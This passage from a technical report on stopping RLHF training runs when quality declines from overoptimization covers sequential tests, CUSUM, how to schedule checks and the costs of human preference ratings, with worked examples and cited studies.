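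Betting can also show how large a drop is. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, run a separate bet against every possible value of a model's accuracy and keep the values not yet ruled out. These values form a confidence sequence, a range that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee when the results determine the stopping time. A team that ends a check early could use a confidence sequence to report how far the win rate fell.

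Methods that allow repeated checks still need independent ratings. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use simulations to show that these methods can certify false differences when test items differ from one another or when results within a conversation are related. In a human check, many ratings by one person could cause the same problem. To address it, the researchers group related results into blocks and bet on each block's average. For human ratings, each block could contain one rater's results.

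### When the model changes between checks

All the methods for ending a check early assume that the comparisons measure one fixed quantity. The team can easily ensure this within a check by taking every answer from the same saved checkpoint, even if training continues. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes stopping rules for model evaluations, warns that the stopping decisions may not be valid if the model drifts during an evaluation.

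Although the model is expected to change between checks, a team might want to carry evidence forward so that several small checks add up to a large one. With betting, this does not cause extra false alarms, because if no checkpoint is worse than its opponent, every bet is still fair or unfavourable and the 5% limit covers the whole run. But a signal would show only that some checkpoint had been worse, not necessarily the latest one.

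The greater problem is that early improvement delays the detection of a later decline. Suppose new checkpoints win 55% of the first 1,000 comparisons against a fixed opponent, and the win rate then drops to 45%. With bets of 10%, the first 1,000 comparisons reduce the money to less than a millionth of a unit. Reaching 20 units from there takes about 3,600 more comparisons, whereas a fresh start would take about 600. Running-total tests such as CUSUM limit this delay by capping how much earlier good results can offset later bad ones.

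Starting afresh at each check avoids the delay but brings back the original problem, because ten separate tests at 5% can again stop a flat run about 40% of the time. The solution is to combine the two kinds of remedy. Each of ten checks gets 0.5% of the error allowance and uses a sequential test to save comparisons. For Wald's test with 90% power against a win rate of 45%, the averages are approximately:

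| True win rate of the new checkpoint | Average comparisons with Wald's test | Comparisons in a fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 150 | 1,488 |
| 52% | 250 | 1,488 |
| 50% | 450 | 1,488 |
| 45% | 890 | 1,488 |

Checks on an improving run end quickly, and most of the money is spent on checks made after quality has levelled off or dropped. A betting test can divide the allowed false-alarm rate among checks in the same way, using a threshold of 200 at each check instead of 20. With a true win rate of 45% and bets of 10%, it would then need about 1,060 comparisons on average to signal.

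## Should a fixed budget buy more frequent checks or larger ones?

If developers judge each check by itself, a few fairly large checks work best. In the example below, nine checks of about 540 comparisons detect a decline sooner than 50 checks of 100. If developers add up the evidence from successive checks, how they split the budget hardly matters, and the main reason not to check often is the fixed cost of organising each check. With either method, it takes many more comparisons to detect a gradual decline much sooner.

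### Judging each check alone

Suppose the developers have a budget of r comparisons for a training run. Measure time as a share of the run, and let h be the interval between checks, so each check has n = rh comparisons. After quality peaks, assume the win rate against the best checkpoint falls steadily, so the margin at time t after the peak is st. With s = 0.5, the win rate falls by 5 points in each tenth of the run.

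The detection delay then has two parts. The decline first has to become large enough to detect. By the earlier sample-size formula, a check of n comparisons has 80% power against a margin of √(c/n), where c is 1.546 for a one-sided 5% false alarm rate. The margin takes √(c/(rh))/s to grow that large. The developers then have to wait for the next check, which takes half an interval on average:

delay ≈ √(c/(rh))/s + h/2

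A longer interval shrinks the first term, because each check is larger, but increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

h = (c/(rs²))^(1/3)

At this interval the first term equals h, so the total delay is 1.5h. With 5,000 comparisons and s = 0.5, h is 0.107. That means about nine checks of 540 comparisons each, with a delay of about 16% of the run.

| Schedule | Drop a check can detect | Time until the drop is that large | Average wait for a check | Total delay |
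|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 checks of 1,000 | 3.9 points | 7.9% of the run | 10% | 18% |
| 9 checks of 540 | 5.4 points | 10.7% | 5.4% | 16% |
| 20 checks of 250 | 7.9 points | 15.7% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 50 checks of 100 | 12.4 points | 24.9% | 1% | 26% |

Fifty small checks do badly because none of them can detect a drop until it reaches 12 points. The next check comes soon after that, but a quarter of the run has already passed by the time the drop is that large.

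Developers don't know s in advance, but a rough estimate is enough. A team that misjudged s by a factor of three would choose an interval about double or half the best one, which would lengthen the delay by only about 14% or 11%, respectively. Larger errors would add more delay. If quality declined four times as slowly as in the example, the best plan would be about four checks of 1,350, and if it declined four times as fast, about 23 checks of 210.

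A larger budget should go mostly into larger checks. With eight times as many comparisons, the best plan has twice as many checks, each four times as large.

This model makes two simplifications that partly cancel, as a fuller calculation below shows. First, it ignores corrections for repeated testing. With a 5% false-positive rate per check, 50 checks would stop a flat run 92% of the time, compared with 23% for five checks. Second, it treats detection as impossible until power reaches 80% and certain from then on, although frequent checks have many chances to catch a drop earlier.

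### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

A single check with 44 wins in 100 comparisons is weak evidence that the true win rate is below 50%, but five such checks in a row are strong evidence. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, combines this evidence by keeping a running total across checks.

1. Set the target at 50 wins, the number expected if the two checkpoints are equally good.
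2. Choose an allowance, usually half the drop the team wants to detect. For a drop of 5 wins, the allowance is 2.5.
3. After each check, subtract the number of wins from 47.5 (the target minus the allowance) and add the result to a running total.
4. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Stop training when the total exceeds a threshold, here 25.

| Check | Wins out of 100 | 47.5 minus wins | Running total |
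|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 49 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 46 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 44 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 48 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 42 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 43 | 4.5 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 45 | 2.5 | 17.0 |
| 9 | 42 | 5.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 43 | 4.5 | 27.0 (stop) |

No check in this example had fewer than 42 wins, so even the lenient rule of stopping at 41 or fewer would have let the run continue. The running total was last at zero after check 2, which suggests that the decline began after that check and makes its checkpoint a natural one to return to.

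CUSUM works much like one of the earlier betting tests, except that the reset in step 4 keeps the money from falling below the starting amount. The allowance pulls the total back toward zero when results fall only slightly short of the target by chance.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies such methods to machine-learning systems, gives common settings of half a standard deviation for the allowance and four standard deviations for the threshold. For 100 comparisons, one standard deviation is 5 wins, so the threshold would be 20 wins. With 50 checks, this threshold would stop a flat run about 13% of the time. Raising it to 25 reduces this to about 5% but lengthens the delay. The review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) shows the same trade-off with simulated data. A threshold of 2 detected a change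 after 60 samples. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have given a false alarm at sample 112.

When checks are small, CUSUM detects a drop much sooner than separate tests do. If the win rate suddenly falls to 45%, CUSUM with a threshold of 25 signals after about ten checks of 100 comparisons. To keep the same 5% false alarm rate over 50 separate tests, developers would have to stop only at 34 wins or fewer. At a true win rate of 45%, that happens in about 2% of checks, so detecting the drop would take more than 50 checks on average.

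*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a similar contrast in real escalator maintenance records. Its version of CUSUM signalled a change by the 16th observation, even with a threshold strict enough to allow only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. A method that judged each observation alone never signalled, even with a threshold that allowed one false alarm in 50. This is a single dataset, and it contains a persistent shift without extreme values, which is the kind of change that favours CUSUM.

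#### Two weaknesses of small pooled checks

Small checks make it harder to keep the opponent up to date, because the stop rule promotes a checkpoint only when it is clearly better, and a check of 100 comparisons rarely shows that. On the gold-reward curve that peaks at step 1,000, the checkpoint from step 600 has 91% of the peak gain. If it is still the opponent after the peak, newer checkpoints will keep winning at least half of their comparisons until about step 1,460, so CUSUM will have no shortfall to detect before then. A second running total can help by adding up wins above 52.5 instead of shortfalls below 47.5. When this total crosses its own threshold, the team promotes the newest checkpoint and resets both totals.

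Pooling also adds up any persistent rater bias. Suppose raters favour the older checkpoint's familiar style by one point, although the two checkpoints are equally good. With 50 checks of 100, the chance that CUSUM stops the run rises from 5% to about 22%. With ten separate checks of 500 and the same overall error rate, the chance of stopping rises to about 15%. CUSUM is more sensitive to small persistent drops, whether they come from the model or from the raters.

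### Why the split hardly matters when evidence is pooled

When the new checkpoint's win rate is 1/2 − δ, each comparison provides about 2δ² nats of evidence against a win rate of 1/2. This is the KL divergence between the two win rates. At a win rate of 45%, 1,000 comparisons provide about 5 nats, whether they come from one check or ten.

Testing each check separately ignores the data from earlier checks, which loses more information when the checks are small, whereas CUSUM keeps most of that information. The next table repeats the example with 5,000 comparisons and a steady decline of 5 points per tenth of the run. Both methods now have about a 5% chance of stopping a flat run, and the delays account for early detection by chance.

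| Schedule | Average delay, each check judged alone | Average delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5 checks of 1,000 | 17% of the run | 17% |
| 10 checks of 500 | 16% | 16% |
| 20 checks of 250 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 checks of 100 | 23% | 17% |

The simplified model was nearly right about the best schedule but exaggerated the harm from very small checks. With ten checks of 500, CUSUM has almost no advantage. CUSUM mainly helps by limiting the loss from a poorly chosen schedule, which matters when nobody knows how fast quality will decline.

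If CUSUM's delay is about the same for five checks as for 50, the best number of checks depends on what each one costs. Every check has some costs that don't depend on its size, such as preparing the batch, briefing raters and reviewing the result. Suppose these cost as much as 100 comparisons. Fifty checks would then leave no budget for comparisons. Twenty checks would leave 3,000 comparisons and a delay of about 20% of the run, while ten would leave 4,000 and a delay of about 17%. When each check is judged alone, the same fixed cost only lowers the best number of checks from nine to about eight, each with about 525 comparisons.

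### How much a larger budget shortens the delay

CUSUM is hard to improve on when the decline is sudden and its size is known. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) summarises the classical results. Lorden showed that, in the limit of very rare false alarms, no other method with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. Moustakides later proved that this holds exactly, even when false alarms are more common. In the limit, the delay is the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the evidence per observation.

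Liang and colleagues extended this to changes that grow after they begin. The delay is then the time needed to accumulate the required amount of evidence, B. If T is the delay as a share of the run, the relation between T and the budget r follows from adding up 2δ² over all the comparisons since the peak.

- If the win rate drops suddenly by δ, the evidence after time T is 2δ²rT. The delay is B/(2δ²r), which is inversely proportional to the budget.
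- If the margin grows steadily as st, the evidence is (2/3)s²rT³. The delay is (3B/(2s²r))^(1/3), so it falls with the cube root of the budget.
- If quality curves down gently from a smooth peak, the margin grows as qt² for some constant q. The evidence is (2/5)q²rT⁵, and the delay falls only with the fifth root of the budget.

| Shape of the decline | Effect of doubling the budget | Budget needed to halve the delay |
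|---|---|---|
| Sudden drop | Delay falls by 50% | 2 times |
| Steady decline | Delay falls by 21% | 8 times |
| Smooth peak | Delay falls by 13% | 32 times |

These are approximations because B also changes slowly with the budget. They also apply to separate checks if the team chooses the best interval for each budget.

Stopping late also loses the least quality when the peak is smooth. On the gold-reward curve, stopping 20% past the peak instead of 40% past it would avoid losing about 5% of the best gain but require roughly 32 times as many comparisons. The benefit may be even smaller for a team that returns to an earlier checkpoint. The delay still wastes computing time, so a team might reasonably buy more comparisons to stop somewhat earlier, but hardly 32 times as many.

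For a growing decline, the theoretically best test is more complicated than the running total above. Each possible starting point for the decline implies a different margin today, so the test has to reprocess past results instead of updating one number. Liang and colleagues limit this work by looking back only over a limited window. When the rate of decline is unknown, their method also estimates it from the data. They tested it on synthetic data and applied it to monitoring pandemics, where new infections grow approximately exponentially at the start of a wave.

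The analysis also covers changes that fade. If quality dips and then recovers, each new comparison adds less evidence, and if this decline is too fast, the total may never reach the threshold. This is often desirable for a stop signal, since a run that recovers by itself should usually continue.

### What factories learned about the same problem

Manufacturers face a similar choice when they monitor a machine that may drift out of adjustment. They measure a few items at intervals, plot the results on a control chart, and look for a fault when a result falls outside the chart's limits. On a Shewhart chart, the simplest kind, they judge each sample alone.

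In 1956, Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, the interval and the limits together, so as to earn approximately the highest average net income. Mortarino (2009), in *Duncan's model for X̄-control charts*, sets out the model in full. Taking a sample of n items costs b + cn, where b is the fixed cost and c the cost per item. The average time between the fault and the sample that reveals it is approximately

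h/(1 − β) − h/2

where 1 − β is the power. With 80% power and a check every tenth of the run, this comes to 7.5% of the run. It is shorter than the delays above because Duncan assumed that the fault appears suddenly at full size. To this time the model adds the time needed to inspect the sample, which for human comparisons would be the time spent waiting for ratings. It then weighs the cost of sampling against the losses from running with a fault and the cost of investigating false alarms.

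In experiments that varied these inputs, a higher fixed cost led to larger samples and longer intervals, and a higher penalty for running with a fault led to shorter intervals. The penalty also had a much larger effect on the hourly loss. Across the 256 combinations Mortarino analysed, raising the fixed cost tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, added about 1.6 on average, while doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 added about 13. Part of the penalty's effect comes from repair time, which no sampling plan can shorten. A training team can use the method but not the best values found for Duncan's process, because that process is repaired and restarted indefinitely, whereas a training run usually ends at the first true signal.

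Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, held the number of observations per hour fixed and compared taking single observations often with taking larger samples less often, for lasting shifts, brief shifts and steady drifts. Single observations worked best overall with CUSUM or an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives recent results more weight than old ones. Shewhart charts needed larger samples and, though simpler, still did worse by almost every other measure.

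This doesn't mean a training team should use only one comparison per check. Engineers often look for shifts of about one standard deviation of a single measurement. A drop in win rate from 50% to 45% is a tenth of the standard deviation of one comparison, so detecting it takes about 100 comparisons to get as much evidence as one measurement gives of the larger shift. Reynolds and Stoumbos also left out the fixed cost of each sample by holding the sampling rate constant.

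*What are the best sample sizes for the Xbar and CUSUM charts?* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2011) accounts for the cost of taking a sample. With that cost included, the best sample size for CUSUM was two or three observations rather than the conventional one. When both charts used their conventional sample sizes, four for the Shewhart (Xbar) chart and one for CUSUM, the simpler Shewhart chart often performed better overall. CUSUM's reputation for efficiency therefore depends partly on ignoring the cost of sampling.

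*Control charts* (Zempléni, Véber and colleagues, 2004) reports a result more favourable to CUSUM. In its model, the best CUSUM chart cost 5–25% less in total than the best simple chart, with the largest savings when faults were rare and false alarms expensive. But the simple charts used one observation at a time, or required up to four in a row to exceed a limit. They could not average a larger sample, which is how a method that judges each check alone catches small shifts. The savings would probably be smaller for a team that can choose the size of its checks, as in the example with ten checks of 500.

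### Checking sooner after a suspicious result

A team can vary the interval between checks based on the last result. In *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals* (1988), Reynolds, Amin and colleagues proposed taking the next sample soon if the last one was close to the limit, and waiting longer if it was close to the target. They found this substantially more efficient than a fixed interval. Other researchers have varied the sample size in the same way, or both the size and the interval.

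With CUSUM, a simple rule is to wait longer before the next check whenever the running total is zero. In the example with checks of 100 comparisons, the total on a flat run is zero after about half of the checks. Instead of checking every 100 steps, the team could wait 150 steps when the total is zero and 45 when it is higher. This keeps the number of checks on a flat run about the same. After a sudden drop to 45%, the total is nearly always above zero, so checks come more than twice as often and the average delay falls from roughly 900 steps to roughly 500.

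A team can follow up a first result by checking a later checkpoint sooner or by collecting a confirmation sample on the current one. If quality is declining gradually, the later checkpoint will have a larger margin, so each comparison will provide more evidence. The confirmation sample is better for finding out whether the first result was a fluke, and the team can pause training while it waits. Both options require raters at short notice, which is easier to arrange with a standing panel than with one hired for each check.

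### A simulation of stopping rules for RLHF

The most direct study of check frequency in RLHF is *EvalStop*, in which Zhang and colleagues simulated a computing platform that trains models for several customers. In the main experiment, the platform had 64 GPUs and 200 training jobs, 80% of them RLHF runs. Of the RLHF runs, 60% overoptimized, with scores on an outside evaluation that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. Scores for the other 40% kept improving to the end, apart from random noise.

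The platform evaluated each RLHF run after every 15% of training. It stopped a run after two successive declines, kept the best checkpoint and gave the processors to other jobs. This rule stopped 99.3% of the overoptimizing runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. It saved 9.9% of the planned computing time and shortened the average time to finish a job by 9.4%.

Other rules were much worse at distinguishing the two kinds of run. Stopping every RLHF run halfway through saved 46.5% of the planned computing time but ended 64.5% of the healthy runs early. A rule based on plateaus in the training loss stopped only 38.3% of the overoptimizing runs, because the loss plateaus in healthy runs too.

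More frequent evaluation saved more:

| Evaluation interval | Planned computing time saved | Share of computing time spent past the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the run | 24.1% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 14.8% | 23.2% |
| 15% | 9.9% | 26.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 34.2% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 29.8% |

With no early stopping, runs spent 34.5% of their computing time past the peak. Frequent evaluation helps partly because the stopping rule requires two declines. Observing them takes at least three evaluations, and a run evaluated every 30% has few left after its peak. For the same reason, a rule requiring four declines, with an evaluation every 15%, stopped at most two of the 200 jobs. A rule based on the size of a decline could stop a run after one large drop and would depend less on the evaluation interval.

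Zhang and colleagues also varied the random noise in each evaluation score. If the score were a human win rate near 50%, a standard deviation of σ would correspond to 1/(4σ²) comparisons, which gives a rough idea of what each noise level would cost with human raters.

| Noise in each score (σ) | Equivalent human comparisons per check | Overoptimizing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
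| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 280 | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 17 | 69.6% | 14.0% |

A check of 100 comparisons may be less reliable than it looks in the simulation, because the simulated scores fell by 10 to 30 points by the end of the run, far more than the few points that typically separate similar models. The simulation also left out plateaus, where the two-decline rule gives most of its false alarms.

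The two tables can't be combined to find the best schedule for a fixed number of human comparisons, because the simulations never varied interval and noise together under one budget. Evaluating every 5% instead of every 15% triples the number of checks. If the total number of comparisons stays the same, each check gets a third as many, and its noise rises by a factor of 1.7. Noise of σ = 0.03 would therefore rise to about 0.05. In the simulations, that increase raised the share of healthy runs stopped by the rule from 2.9% to 7.2% with the original number of checks. Tripling the checks would probably raise the false alarm rate further, because there would be more chances for two declines in a row.

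Zhang and colleagues suggest that frequent evaluation can save more than it costs. That is plausible for their automatic evaluations, which took one to five minutes each, but human comparisons take much longer and cost more. They considered CUSUM but chose the two-decline rule because platform operators can easily understand it. Their noise was independent from one evaluation to the next, and they acknowledge that correlated noise would probably cause more false alarms. All the training curves were synthetic, and they say the main remaining test is to run the rule on records of real training runs.

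## What does a check cost, and when does it repay the cost?

At 2026 prices, the ratings for a check of 600 comparisons cost roughly $600 to $6,000 and take a day or two to arrive. A check rarely saves enough computing time to justify the expense and delay unless the training run is very expensive. A better reason to pay for checks is to keep a degraded model from reaching users. But if the team has saved its checkpoints, a careful evaluation after training can often prevent that with fewer comparisons.

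### The price of one comparison

Lambert (2026) estimates in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. This cost is mostly hourly pay multiplied by reading time, and both vary widely.

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people chose between pairs of answers, averaging about 57 seconds per choice. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where people read long answers to deliberately difficult questions, a choice took 419 seconds.

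Pay varies even more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid crowdworkers £9 an hour, about $12. The job board AITraining.jobs listed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, 2026 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*). Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI models, reports an average of $90 an hour. In January, Fortune (2026) put Mercor's average at $86, with listings from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

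| Rater | Hourly pay | Easy comparison (57 seconds) | Hard comparison (419 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker | $12 | $0.19 | $1.40 |
| Median advertised job | $50 | $0.79 | $5.82 |
| Average Mercor expert | $90 | $1.43 | $10.48 |
| Attorney | $400 | $6.33 | $46.56 |

The two middle rows fit Lambert's range well. They leave out platform fees and breaks, so the actual cost would be higher. Some teams pay much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the data behind a family of reward models, estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work on each.

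Simple comparisons were already in this range a few years ago. In 2023, Google Cloud's labeling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for a Reddit post and two summaries. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, put the cost at ¥6.3 for three people to judge one pair, or about $0.30 per judgment.

Asking raters to explain their choices can add a lot of time or very little. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, spoken explanations raised the total to about six minutes per pair. On the difficult questions in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, marking good and bad passages added only 9% to the time, probably because the raters had already done most of the work by reading closely. A team with hard prompts could therefore learn why people dislike a checkpoint with little extra rater time.

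Lambert puts the price of a language model's judgment below one cent, but the price depends on the model and how much text it processes. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.0025 for a self-hosted model that uses 10,000 tokens per example, and about $0.36 for the commercial model GPT-5.2 Pro. At $0.36, an automatic judgment costs more than an easy comparison by a crowdworker.

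### What each round costs before the first rating

Generating the answers is cheap. A check of 600 comparisons needs 1,200 answers. At 1,000 tokens each, they would cost about $200 even at GPT-5.2 Pro's price of $168 per million output tokens. Most developers can run their own model for much less.

Preparing and screening raters costs more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the raters who labeled TikTok comments for hate speech earned £234, including £72 for eight hours of testing and piloting. The platform's fee added another £78. Testing and piloting took up a large share of this small study's spending, though the same eight hours would be a minor expense for a large company.

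Quality control can raise the price further. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples to work out whether "they" meant one person or several. Keeping only some of their answers raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples, more than the $68.75 cost of using carefully recruited local students.

A training team can avoid some of these costs by keeping the same panel from check to check. A half-hour briefing for 20 raters at $50 an hour costs $500. Sampling and a few hours of staff time could plausibly bring the total to about $1,000 per check. At $10 per comparison, that equals the price of 100 comparisons, which is the fixed cost assumed earlier in choosing how often to check.

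Setting up human evaluation from scratch costs far more. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly batches. Teams use the first weeks for calibration and expect to discard more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. They also have to book specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A team that starts looking for raters only after a run looks suspicious will probably get them too late.

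### The bill for a whole run

Ten checks of 600 comparisons each cost $6,000 at $1 per comparison, or $60,000 at $10. Each check has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5 points, with a 5% false alarm rate. Limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole run nearly doubles the cost, and detecting a drop half as large quadruples it.

| Detectable drop | False alarm limit | Comparisons in ten checks | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $10 each |
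|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5% per check | 6,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 points | 5% per run | 11,680 | $11,680 | $116,800 |
| 2.5 points | 5% per check | 24,000 | $24,000 | $240,000 |
| 2.5 points | 5% per run | 46,720 | $46,720 | $467,200 |

Fixed costs of $1,000 per check add $10,000 to every row, which matters much more when ratings are cheap than when they are expensive.

Ending checks early with Wald's sequential test lowers the cost of ratings. If quality has levelled off, ten checks would average about 450 comparisons each and together cost about $4,500 to $45,000, with false alarms still limited to 5% over the whole run.

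### Should training pause while the ratings arrive?

Twenty people working at the same time could finish 600 easy comparisons in half an hour, or 600 hard ones in three and a half hours, but in practice scheduling takes up most of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports collecting 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week from fewer than 20 annotators. At that rate, 600 would take one to one and a half working days. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, crowdworkers finished each study within two days, while students who worked for course credit needed several weeks.

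The cost of a two-day wait depends on the run. Lambert reports that the final training stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly documented reasoning model, took 21 days on 224 GPUs. That stage used automatically checkable rewards instead of human preferences, but it gives a realistic idea of scale. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $10,750 a day and $226,000 in total.

If the team pauses for two days at each of ten checks, the run takes 41 days instead of 21. If the GPUs sit idle, the pauses also cost about $215,000, more than three times the price of the ratings at $10 each. If training continues during the checks, the team loses work only if it decides to stop after a check, when it returns to an earlier checkpoint and discards two days of training.

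Pausing a run during a check is cheaper only when the share of the computing budget wasted during the pause is smaller than the chance that the check will end the run. If the GPUs sit idle, that share is 100%, so pausing never saves money. If other jobs can use the GPUs and only 10% of their value is lost, pausing saves money when the chance of a stop exceeds 10%. A routine check on a flat run has a 5% chance of ending it, so pausing wouldn't save money in that case.

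Pausing makes more sense after a first warning. If one checkpoint in ten has really dropped to a 45% win rate, and the team uses the two-sample confirmation rule described earlier, the second sample has about a 55% chance of confirming a first warning. Continuing to train while waiting for it would therefore waste the computing time more often than not.

### A rule for deciding whether to check

Checks are worth buying when the losses they are expected to prevent exceed their cost, including the cost of false alarms:

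q × D × [S + (1 − f) × H] > C + (1 − q) × a × B

- q is the chance that the run overoptimizes, and D is the chance that the checks catch it.
- S is the computing cost that an early stop saves.
- H is the harm from releasing a degraded model, in dollars, and f is the chance that the evaluation before release would catch the problem anyway.
- C is the cost of the checks.
- a is the chance of a false alarm in a healthy run, and B is the value of the improvement that the false alarm would cost.

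Suppose quality peaks on day 14 of the 21-day run. If the win rate then falls as fast as in the earlier example, the average detection delay with ten checks of 600 is about a sixth of the run, or 3.5 days. That puts the detecting check on day 17.5, and its ratings arrive two days later. Stopping on day 19.5 saves 1.5 days of computing, or about $16,000.

The chance of overoptimization is hard to estimate. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions of Meta's chat model deployed after its launch improved engagement, and they attribute the one failure to overoptimization. One failure in eight is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 53%. The *EvalStop* simulation assumed 60%. With q at 30% and D at 80%, the expected saving in computing time is less than $4,000, while the checks cost $16,000 or $70,000 including fixed costs.

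The checks can therefore pay for themselves only by preventing harm. If a healthy run has a 4% chance of a false alarm and each false alarm forfeits an improvement worth $100,000, false alarms add $2,800 to the expected cost. The next table shows how large the harm from a bad release must be for the checks to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the evaluation before release catches the decline | Harm needed, $1 comparisons | Harm needed, $10 comparisons |
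|---|---|---|
| 0% | $62,000 | $290,000 |
| 50% | $125,000 | $570,000 |
| 90% | $620,000 | $2.9 million |

Overoptimization may do more harm than even the largest of these figures in a product with millions of users, but less than the smallest in a research model that few people use. The harm needed for a check to repay its cost is also sensitive to q. If only one run in eight overoptimizes, the figure in the middle row at $1 per comparison rises from $125,000 to about $360,000.

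A gradual release reduces the harm a bad version can do, which makes checks during training less valuable. Meta usually gives a new version to 10% of users for a week and compares them with another 10% who keep the old one. If the team withdraws a bad version at the end of the test, most users never see it. However, the test finds problems by exposing some users to them, which would be hard to justify if the possible harm were serious.

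### How saved checkpoints make late detection cheaper

If the team discovers the decline only on day 21, it has wasted the seven days of computing since the peak, which cost about $75,000. Without a saved copy from day 14, it would also have to repeat the first 14 days, for another $150,000. A copy of a 32-billion-parameter model with everything needed to resume training takes up roughly 450 gigabytes, which costs about $9 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte.

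Saved checkpoints also let the team finish the run and look for the peak afterwards. If quality rises and then falls, the team doesn't have to compare every checkpoint. With ten saved checkpoints, it can start by comparing the fifth with the eighth. If the eighth is better, the peak must come after the fifth, so the next comparison is between the eighth and the tenth. At most four comparisons will find the best checkpoint, provided that each one is right.

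In the example, the search's four rounds of 600 comparisons cost $6,400 at $1 per comparison or $28,000 at $10, including fixed costs. Ten checks during training cost $16,000 or $70,000 at the same rates. The search also can't end a healthy run because of a false alarm. Some rounds will pick the wrong checkpoint, but this is most likely when the two checkpoints are nearly equal, so little quality is lost.

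For a 21-day run with these odds, checking during training is cheaper when the run costs more than about $560,000 with $1 comparisons, or $2.5 million with $10 comparisons. Below those thresholds, the extra ratings cost more than the computing they save. But the search assumes the curve has a single peak, so a dip and recovery could lead it to the wrong checkpoint. Comparing the chosen checkpoint with the starting model and the final one would catch the worst mistakes.

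For short runs, searching afterwards may be the only option. Meta's PPO runs for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 lasted 200 to 400 iterations. At about 330 seconds per iteration for the largest model, that is 18 to 37 hours, so a run could end before the ratings from its first check arrived.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint does not undo all the damage done after the peak. Lambert explains that preference data works best when it comes from the current model or a close relative, so data bought on a degraded checkpoint's answers may be of little use for the restored one. Under a $500,000 contract, a few weeks of such data could cost more than the GPUs. Restoring a checkpoint also cannot help if quality has fallen since the start of training, as it may have in the legal reasoning model described earlier. And if the team resumes training from a good checkpoint with the same reward model, quality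 is likely to decline again.

### What development teams do

The Llama 2 team used cheap measurements for most decisions and human ratings for a few. In each of five rounds of RLHF, the team first compared candidates by their scores from its latest reward models, which saved money and time. It then validated major versions with human evaluation. During PPO runs, it used evaluations on held-out prompts for early stopping.

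The team knew that its reward models might drift away from human preferences, so it also scored answers with a reward model trained on public data, and saw no drift. As a last safeguard, it included answers from both the new model and the previous one in the next round of preference data, so the raters' choices showed whether the new model was worse at no extra cost.

Reusing ratings collected to train reward models is the cheapest kind of human check, because the team is already paying for them. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2's reward models, and a check of 600 would have been 0.04% of them. To get more diverse answers, Meta also varied how randomly the models chose their words, so the ratings are not a perfectly clean comparison of the models. A team that wants to use such data as a stop signal should set aside some pairs with the same settings for both models.

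The main human evaluation was much larger, with more than 4,000 prompts and three people judging each pair of answers on a seven-point scale. A comparison of that size takes about 12,000 ratings, which would cost $12,000 to $120,000 at Lambert's prices. If raters agree 73% of the time, those ratings are equivalent to about 6,250 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of about 1.6 percentage points if there are no ties. But many results were ties, including 31.5% of those against ChatGPT. The published results also compare Llama 2 with other developers' models, so they would show a decline between its own versions only indirectly.

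Nie and colleagues describe a more recent process with a similar division of labor. Before the public launch of Meta's chat model, annotators talked with each new version and its predecessor side by side, choosing between two answers at every turn. The conversation then continued with a randomly chosen answer, regardless of the annotator's preference, so that the history would not favor either model. After the launch, week-long tests on real users replaced these comparisons. Automatic scores still helped to choose which checkpoints to test, and the failure of version 12 shows how a bad checkpoint could pass this screening.

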